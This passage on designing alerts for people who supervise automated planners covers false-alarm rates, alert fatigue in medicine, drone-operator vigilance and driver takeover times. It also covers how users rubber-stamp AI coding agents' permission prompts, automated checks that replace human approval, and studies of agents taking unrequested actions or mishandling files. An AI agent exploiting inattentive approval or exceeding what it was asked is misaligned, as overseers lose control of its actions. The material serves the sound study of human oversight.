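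Even when operators can change the interval, the designer still has to choose a good default. In 33 of the 87 missions with a dial, the operator never changed the interval, and many who did change it stayed close to the starting value. For that mission, 45 seconds looks like the safest default. Operators who started at 45 seconds did at least as well on every measure as those who started at 30 or 120, though the scenarios may explain some of this. The workload figures from Clare's busier mission are also a reason to choose 45 seconds over 30. A mission with slower vehicles or fewer targets would need its own default, and the designer would have to test it both with people who use the dial and with people who leave it alone.

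## What happens when a planner alerts too often?

*Over-alerting* means interrupting so often, or with so many false alarms, that the interruptions do more harm than good. A planner can over-alert even if it judges its own plans well, because most plans have nothing wrong with them.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose 1 plan in 100 is faulty. The planner raises an alarm for 95% of faulty plans and, by mistake, for 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are faulty, and the planner flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound plans, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true. The general formula is:

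share of alarms that are true = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of plans that are faulty, *h* is the share of faulty plans that the planner flags, and *f* is the share of sound plans that it flags. If half of all plans were faulty, 95% of the same planner's alarms would be true. So a planner that does well in a test with many faults may still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only five of the 9,410 plans that pass without one are faulty.

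The designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the planner will then miss more faults. Suppose the planner gives each plan a suspicion score, and the scores of sound and faulty plans form two overlapping bell curves of the same width. For 10,000 plans, different thresholds give these results:

| Share of sound plans flagged | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
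|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 10 | 85% |

In the earlier example of a 20-second review that might save 600 seconds, an interruption was worthwhile if the plan had more than a 4.2% chance of being wrong. Moving from the 1% row to the 5% row catches 12 more faults but adds 396 false alarms, so only about 3% of the extra alarms are true, and most of them are not worth sending. Across all the alarms in the 5% row, 16% are true, which is well above 4.2%, so a designer who looks only at this average will set the threshold too low.

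The same trade-off appears in Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. In its "auto mode", a separate check replaces the user's approval of each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check re-examined those flags, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, adding the slower check would raise the share of flagged actions that were dangerous from 10% to 68%.

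The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real actions. Still, the second check probably did better than raising the first check's threshold would have. If the scores followed the bell curves assumed above, a threshold high enough to flag only 0.4% of harmless actions would have missed about 41% of dangerous ones.

### How false alarms change what people do

People who have experienced many false alarms may come to doubt the system and stop acting on its warnings. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Because the effect comes from a learned belief about the alarms, it should depend mainly on the proportion that are false.

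An operator who doubts the alarms may also respond to every one, but more slowly, finishing other work first or looking for evidence before acting. This is often sensible when only 16% of alarms are true, but it does harm when time is short, such as when a target is about to escape.

Approval by habit is different because it depends on how many similar prompts a person has answered. After fifty harmless confirmation requests, an operator may approve the next one before reading it, without having formed any view of the planner's reliability. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. So a long record of approvals may not mean that a person trusts the agent.

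Another common response is to answer alarms about as often as they are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about one in ten answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Matching can waste most of an alarm system's value. In the first example, the operator gets 590 alarms, reviews take 20 seconds each and catch 80% of faults, and each caught fault saves 600 seconds. Answering every alarm takes about 3.3 hours and saves about 12.7 hours. Answering a random 16% of them takes half an hour and saves only two hours. An operator who can see which alarms look plausible would do better than one who picks at random.

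### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer defined compliance as acting on an alarm and reliance as assuming that all is well when there is no alarm. Meyer also worked out that an ideal operator's compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often all is well during silence. The operator should therefore comply little with a planner that has many false alarms and few misses, but rely on it a lot.

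People do not fully separate compliance from reliance. In an experiment reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), participants did a tracking task while an automated aid monitored a system for failures. Misses reduced only reliance, as Meyer's analysis predicts. But false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, meaning that people who had seen many false alarms also trusted the aid less when it was silent, even though frequent false alarms are no reason to doubt silence. False alarms also harmed overall performance more than misses did.

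In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes while an aid monitored the simulated drone's systems. Two versions of the aid were 60% reliable, but one tended to give false alerts and the other tended to miss failures. The results fitted Meyer's distinction. In two related experiments, false alarms went with poorer handling of system failures, while misses went with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks. A pilot who can't assume that no alert means no failure has to keep checking the gauges, which takes attention from everything else.

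Later experiments disagree about how far the effects overlap. Rice (2009) used aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable and found that each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance, although false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that false alarms weakened reliance but misses did not weaken compliance, as measured by people's response times and how much evidence they required before acting. False alarms may have a wider effect because people notice them more. Operators see the mistake immediately when they check a false alarm, but they may never learn about a miss.

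Outside the laboratory, false alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 collision warnings at five American air traffic control centers. About 45% of the warnings were false, yet controllers at centers with more false warnings were no slower to respond and showed no sign of ignoring more true ones. They had often seen the conflict and begun to deal with it before the warning came. Controllers can check a warning against the aircraft on their own screens, so they are better protected from the cry-wolf effect than an operator who depends on the planner for information about a fault.

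Experiments that match the two aids for overall reliability also trade misses for false alarms one for one, which designers can rarely do. When faults are uncommon, each extra fault caught brings many false alarms. In the table above, catching 12 more faults meant accepting 396 more false alarms. Even if one miss does far more damage than one false alarm, the false alarms may do more harm in total.

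### How reliable must an aid be?

In a review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be useful. Below that, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Reliability also made more difference when people were busy. The two 60% reliable aids compared in the simulated drone flights fall below this threshold, so pilots might have done better without either.

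In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley later tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. People told signals from noise better with the 85% and 96% aids, but not with the 60% one. This is consistent with a limit somewhere between 60% and 85%, although it shows only that the 60% aid didn't help, not that it made performance worse.

The 70% figure is easy to misapply when faults are rare. If 1 plan in 100 is faulty, a planner that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time but catches no faults. The planner that flags 95% of faulty plans and 5% of sound ones is right 95% of the time, well above 70%, but 84% of its alarms are false. For rare faults, the share of alarms that are true and the share of faults missed are more useful than overall reliability.

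### Overridden alerts in medicine

Hospitals have studied over-alerting in daily use for many years. Prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug interactions. A doctor who goes ahead anyway *overrides* the alert. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

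An 80% override rate does not prove that doctors ignore alerts or that the alerts are useless. If only 16% of alerts were true, a doctor who judged every one correctly would override the other 84%. A doctor who overrides an alert can also still act on it. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for overriding, and a doctor who keeps both drugs may order extra tests because of the alert.

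The share of overrides that were appropriate is more informative, but it can also mislead. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. Out of 100 alerts, then, doctors override about 76 appropriately and 14 inappropriately, and accept 10. Even if all 10 accepted alerts deserved action, doctors still overrode 14 of the 24 alerts that did.

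Primary care has a similar problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. These clinicians may not be typical, however. Across the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

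A high override rate is not necessarily a sign of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose identifying fatigue by a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They also note that fatigue should raise override rates for all kinds of alert. If doctors wrongly override one kind in particular, they may be underestimating the danger it warns of, or the alert may explain that danger badly. Sending fewer of those alerts would not solve either problem.

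Alerts can improve prescribing even if doctors override many of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 58 reported an improvement. The evidence from randomized trials was weaker, with improvements in eight of 13. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria. Only 11 measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

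Making alerts harder to override can backfire, even when an override rate near zero would look like success. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that came close to forbidding doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped the warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early, though Bell and colleagues do not count these effects as harm to patients.

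The best test of showing doctors only important alerts comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker and colleagues had the units switch, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug interactions. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 26.2 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and doctors properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations they used.

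So a more selective system improved care as well as reducing interruptions, but the 12% does not measure the benefit of cutting alerts alone. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the new software added well-chosen alerts there instead of removing poor ones.

### Approving an agent's actions

Users of AI agents face similarly frequent confirmation requests, for example before a programming agent runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's description of auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

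These figures alone are weak evidence about attention. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they will refuse when they see a reason to. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between plans and commands does not measure how carefully they read each.

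A better test is whether people catch a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered at least 50 prompts.

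The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful in their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Because the earlier prompts were both numerous and harmless, the experiment cannot separate habit from the cry-wolf effect. Even so, 17% is a poor result for people who had barely begun, so repetition explains only part of the problem.

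Such a low catch rate also changes whether a prompt is worth sending. If the operator catches 13.6% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold in the 20-second example rises from 4.2% to about 25%. (A reflexive click takes much less than 20 seconds, so the prompt may still be worth the time. The greater danger is that everyone then assumes a person has checked the action.)

As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in. According to The Decoder's report on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. However, the frequency of interruptions does not show whether users notice the actions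 that matter.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers reported that they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who did not, and this association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. The figures rely on developers' reports of their own habits.

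Sometimes even an attentive user could not make a good decision from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that file to run, and a reminder to pay attention would not reveal what that code does.

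### Sending fewer prompts

If false alarms were the main problem, removing them should help people review the remaining prompts better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a test. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others saw only the ten actions a model had picked for review, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the assistant could take, had to ask about, or could never take.

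| | Approve every action | Model picks prompts | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model raised the share of prompts that concerned unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, but people did not block more of those actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue or a cry-wolf effect to develop, so there may have been little for the model to improve. Users might also have wanted some of the unrequested actions. For example, most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

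Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Their "never" rules may have removed some actions they would have refused, but counting every blocked action as a refusal only lowers the approval rate to about 58%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the groups were not fully random.

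Other systems remove the person from most decisions. A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment in which an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox protects the user only if someone has set its limits correctly.

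Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, far more than the testers did. This result is strong evidence against relying on hurried approvals, but weaker evidence against relying on careful ones, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. When auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.

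### Grading and grouping alerts

A *graded alert* shows how likely or how serious a problem is, so a designer can keep the weaker warnings without making every warning equally urgent. In the first table, 182 alarms pass the stricter 1% threshold, and 46% of those are true. The planner could label those 182 "likely" and the other 408 "possible". An operator who reviewed only the likely ones would see 83 of the 95 flagged faults while checking less than a third of the alarms.

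In experiments, people have not gained much from this extra information. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found that people did about as well with an aid that gave a simple yes or no as with one that gave graded judgments. It also tested confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, but people fell well short of the best possible use of the aid in every format. However, participants judged one signal at a time, and grades may be more useful to an operator choosing which of several waiting alerts to open.

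Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. Only one graded its alerts by severity. Doctors at that hospital accepted 29% of all alerts, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%. But the first hospital's software did not let doctors override the most severe alerts, so the 100% does not show that they read them more closely. Acceptance rates also do not show whether patients came to less harm.

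Grouping alarms reduces interruptions without discarding any alarms. If 16% of alarms are true and the alarms are independent, a group of five contains at least one true alarm 58% of the time. Each interruption is then more likely to be worthwhile, but the operator still has to work out which alarms are true. With agents, a designer can group decisions by asking the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people examine plans, though a plan may not include a dangerous command that the agent chooses later. Grouping also delays the first alarm until the last one arrives, which makes it unsuitable for a target that may escape within a minute.

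## What happens when a planner alerts too rarely?

Stricter thresholds and grouped alerts reduce interruptions, but they can lead to *under-alerting*, where the planner interrupts so rarely, or so late, that the operator misses problems or is unready to act on them. Some of the harm comes directly from faults the operator never learns about. The rest builds up between alerts, because a person with little to do gets worse at the few tasks that remain.

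### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this decline in industrial plants that ran largely under automatic control. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining job is usually to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes both harder.

According to experiments by Mackworth that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor it instead. But then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months probably won't.

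Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner again. At the moment of takeover the plant is also likely to be misbehaving, so the operator needs more skill than usual. (Bainbridge inferred this loss from how skills depend on practice and did not measure it.)

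The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. A person who checks an AI agent's work only at the end has a similar problem, though it is usually less urgent.

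Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Evidence for complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the software missed. For some participants, the software detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had a constant detection rate were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

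People noticed failures very efficiently when watching for malfunctions was their only task, regardless of how reliable the software was. The participants could evidently monitor the software, but they gave their attention to other work when they had some. This is some evidence against the idea that people can't watch a quiet display, although each session lasted only 30 minutes, about where Mackworth's limit begins.

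People who lose track of a situation also respond more slowly when they have to step in. In an experiment that automated a navigation task, participants with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the automation failed. Engineers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem.

Researchers disagree about how far laboratory results on vigilance apply to real work, and Wohleber et al. (2019) describe two positions in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock blames declining vigilance on typical laboratory displays, which bore people and give them no sense of control. Warm and colleagues argue that automation turns active work into monitoring, which makes a decline more likely however good the display is. A long mission with a realistic display, in which people can act whenever they like, is a better test of what happens to a planner's operator.

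### Four hours with four vehicles

Hart (2010) ran such a test in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* by slowing down the four-vehicle mission. Thirty people each supervised the vehicles for four hours. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one target appeared per hour. Replan prompts came every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the participant. Three people at a time sat in a mock control room, each with a separate mission. They could talk, read, use their phones or browse the internet on a second screen.

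Required tasks took up 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants kept themselves busy for 11.4% of it, or about 27 minutes, mostly by reviewing extra schedules and creating extra search tasks. Those who got a prompt every 10 minutes were no busier overall than those who got one every 30.

Hart used video recordings to classify what people paid attention to. On average, they gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time and watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22%. For the other 44% they were distracted and not looking at the mission at all. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then leveled off. However, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that reaction times to the system's prompts in this experiment generally got shorter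 over the four hours. Practice may have made up for the distraction.

Hart ranked participants by how quickly they found targets and destroyed hostile ones, and by how many. The people near the top had little in common:

| | Full attention | Watching while doing something else | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| Second place | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Third place | 51% | 26% | 23% |
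| Sixth place | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| Seventh place | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| Average of the top eight | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The winner, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and was busy for 15% of the mission. The runner-up spent two hours in a heated political debate but turned back to the mission about every 86 seconds. If those checks were evenly spaced, a new event would have gone unseen for about 43 seconds on average. That delay does little harm when a vehicle needs an hour to cross the map, but in the original ten-minute mission it could have made him lose a target. The woman he was debating also looked away from the conversation whenever he did, but she turned to a project on her laptop instead of the mission, and she did not reach the top eight.

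It seems that regular checks can make up for a lot of distraction. But Hart picked the top eight by score and then looked for an explanation, so this is only a hypothesis. Across all 30 people, those who paid more attention tended to do better, although the correlation was modest and could be chance (*p* = 0.056). MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* states that operators "performed better, with a little distraction", which goes further than the evidence, because nobody assigned some participants to be distracted and others not.

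Busier participants found and destroyed targets sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. Hart suggests that their interventions delayed tracking assignments that the planner would have handled better alone. Operators who invent work to stay awake can therefore make tracking worse.

The people who do well on quiet missions may also differ from those who do well on busy ones. In the fast version, the nine operators who worked best with the planner played more video games than average, and none had military experience. In Hart's version, six of the top eight had military experience, compared with 43% of all participants. Video-game players in that version were slower to destroy hostile targets or destroyed fewer of them.

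Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily harm performance. Of the two missions, the four-hour one produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of its participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five of the 30 destroyed neither. The missions are hard to compare because the four-hour one had two hostile targets and the ten-minute one had five. Even if the average score looks acceptable, an individual operator may fail to destroy any targets.

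### Do extra prompts help a bored operator?

If frequent checks explain the runner-up's success, a planner could prompt everyone to make them. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tried this with nine students. Each ran two four-hour missions on different days. In one of them, a doorbell-like chime played through wireless headphones to call their attention back to the mission. The chimes became more and less frequent in a cycle modeled on the runner-up's behavior. (Mkrtchyan and colleagues put his distraction at 45%, Hart's table puts it at 37%, and Mastracchio and colleagues put it at almost a third, so the pattern they were copying is itself uncertain.)

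The chimes had no significant effect on performance, how busy people were or how they divided their attention. If anything, scores were slightly lower with the chimes. Some participants found them confusing because they were already working on the mission when a chime prompted them to look at it.

The most distracted student may have been an exception. His attention to the mission rose and fell with the chimes, and he scored above the group's average in the session with chimes and below it in the session without. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. If Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested nine people separately for such a pattern at the usual 5% level, there was a 37% chance that at least one would show it by luck.

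This null result leaves open whether prompts help bored people, because the participants were hardly bored. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment, and most scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. The chimes also carried no information. Prompts containing a question about the mission might work better, though Hart's participants did no more work in total when replan prompts came three times as often.

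Bainbridge doubted two older remedies. Plants often made operators keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another suggestion was to create artificial faults so that operators had something to detect, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make the automation itself fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored better when the software's reliability kept changing, but few designers would deliberately make a planner less reliable.

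A more promising approach is to leave the operator some real work. Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation, which divide a task between person and machine so that the person stays involved. In the four-vehicle mission, the obvious task to leave to operators is choosing where to search, because they contributed most there. None of these experiments tested whether that would keep someone alert for four hours.

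### How much warning does a takeover need?

A planner that has been silent for an hour may suddenly need its operator. Researchers have measured the operator's response most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time and alert the driver to take over in situations the software can't handle. The *takeover time* runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The *time budget* is how long the driver has after the alert before the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what its software can do.

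*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that range reflects how much time people had to take over. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where participants didn't need to hurry.

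Comparisons within studies show what makes a difference:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Request includes sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
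| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

(The figures for closed eyes, for sound and vibration, and for anticipation each come from five or fewer studies.)

If people take over from a planner one second faster when they have done it recently, an operator who gets one alarm a month will nearly always respond as slowly as a beginner.

A designer who sets the time budget by the average will leave many people short of time. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3, and follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few people take much longer than the rest. The share of drivers who have not yet acted when the time runs out would be:

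| Time budget | Drivers still not in control |
|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 41% |
| 5 seconds | 6% |
| 7 seconds | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.1% |

Even this is too optimistic a guide to safety. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot establish a safe time budget. They also measured how soon people acted rather than how well, and a driver who brakes hard after two seconds may have understood only that something was wrong.

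Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found that studies recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Many experiments use 7 seconds, but in the study that made that figure popular, drivers given 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation. If a request comes well before any visible hazard, however, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. It is also unclear how well simulator results apply on the road. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds.

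These seconds should not be carried over to other planners. A driver can look up and see the road, while an operator returning to four vehicles has to work out where they are, what they are doing and why. The warning has to cover each stage:

warning needed = time to notice the alarm + time to rebuild the picture + time to decide and act

In the earlier example of an escaping target, the planner could show a quiet signal for 45 seconds before raising an alarm because the operator was already following the mission. An operator who has been reading a book might need 40 of those seconds to catch up, which leaves five for the quiet signal. The less information the operator has received from the planner, the earlier the planner has to raise the alarm, and the weaker the evidence will be at that point that anything is wrong.

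Some failures happen too quickly for a person to respond. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Why missing alerts are hard to see

A planner's misses are harder to discover than its false alarms because a miss gives the operator no alert to check. Out of 10,000 plans, the planner in the previous section raised 495 false alarms and missed five faults. The operator would discover all the false alarms during normal work. To discover the five misses before they did damage, someone would have to examine plans that the planner had not flagged, and a random sample of 100 of these would have about a 5% chance of including a miss.

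A designer who adjusts the planner in response to complaints will hear a lot about needless alerts and almost nothing about missing ones, so each adjustment will tend to make the planner alert less often. The operator will then have less reason to watch it, which makes the remaining faults harder to catch without an alert.

Good automation can also hide a fault while it grows. Bainbridge noted that a control system may "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the system can no longer cope. A planner could do the same by sending other vehicles to cover for a drone whose engine was slowly losing power. The mission score would hold steady, so no alarm would trigger, and the operator would learn of the problem only when the drone came down. Bainbridge proposed that automation also monitor for unusual changes in the quantities it controls. This planner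 would then alert the operator that it kept reassigning one drone's tasks, even if every target was still under observation.

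## Can a planner manage a limited budget of operator attention?

One way to discourage both too many and too few alarms is to limit how many a planner can send and penalize it heavily for any failure it doesn't warn about. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition built on this idea. In the competition, software agents ran a simulated power grid and could send alarms to an imaginary operator, whose attention the organizers modeled as a budget.

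RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, had held similar competitions since 2019. The winning agents had become better at running the grid, but Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, judged them still far too unreliable to run it alone. The 2021 edition therefore also tested whether an agent could predict when it was about to fail.

### The grid and the budget

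Every five minutes, the agent receives the state of the grid and can act. It can switch lines on or off or rearrange the connections inside a substation, which is cheap, or change how much the power stations produce, which is expensive. There are more than 70,000 possible cheap actions.

A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects automatically. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, the line's power then moves to the remaining lines and may overload them too. If any customers lose power, the run ends and counts as a blackout. To make blackouts more likely, a second program disconnects one line about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agent can simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it, but it doesn't know which line will fail next.

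An alarm names one of three areas of the grid as the source of the trouble. The attention budget follows three rules:

- Each alarm uses 1 unit, and the agent can't send one if it has less than that.
- The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day while the agent is silent.
- The budget can't rise above 3 units.

The budget therefore takes 16 hours to recover from one alarm and two days to refill from empty. Once it is full, the agent gains nothing by saving more.

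An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. Any later, and an operator would have no time to study the problem. Any earlier, and the organizers considered the warning too vague. The ideal is 35 minutes. Each simulated week gets an alarm score:

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout, with an alarm 35 minutes before that names the right area | 100 |
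| Blackout, with an alarm 35 minutes before that names the wrong area | 67 |
| Blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |

Alarms at other valid times earn less. (The published formula reduces the score in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes, so an alarm 20 minutes before a blackout would earn 40 points if it named the right area. But the scores that Marot and colleagues list fit the square of that distance, which gives 64.)

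The alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid, including blackouts, makes up the other 70%. Needless alarms affect the score only by using up the attention budget.

### How one alarm can block another

Suppose an agent starts the day with 1.25 units. At 4:00 a line overloads, and the agent sends an alarm but then fixes the problem itself. At 10:00 there is a blackout that the agent saw coming. The table compares this day with one on which the agent stayed silent at 4:00:

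| Time | Event | Budget if it sends the early alarm | Budget if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The day begins | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4:00 | An overload that the agent can fix | 1.50, then 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 9:25 | The ideal time to warn of the blackout | 0.84, so it can't send an alarm | 1.84, then 0.84 |
| 10:00 | Blackout | Alarm score of −200 | Alarm score of 100 if it named the right area |

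The early alarm lowers the alarm score by 300 points, which takes 90 points off that week's total score. The agent could have avoided this by keeping one unit in reserve for serious trouble, because at 4:00 it had only half a unit to spare.

The rule for a single decision assigned a fixed penalty to an interruption. Here the penalty is the risk that an alarm will block a more important one, which depends on how much of the budget remains. An agent with 3 units can send an alarm and still have two more available, while an agent with 1.5 units must wait eight hours after sending one before it can send another.

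The competition's results allow only a rough estimate of that risk, because blackouts don't come at random. The lost line that caused the first overload may stay out for hours, so the agent is most likely to need a second alarm soon after the first. The winning agent had eight blackouts in about 132 simulated days, or one every 16 or 17 days. If blackouts did come at random, an eight-hour gap would have about a 2% chance of containing one, and an alarm would be worth sending if its chance of being right were higher than that.

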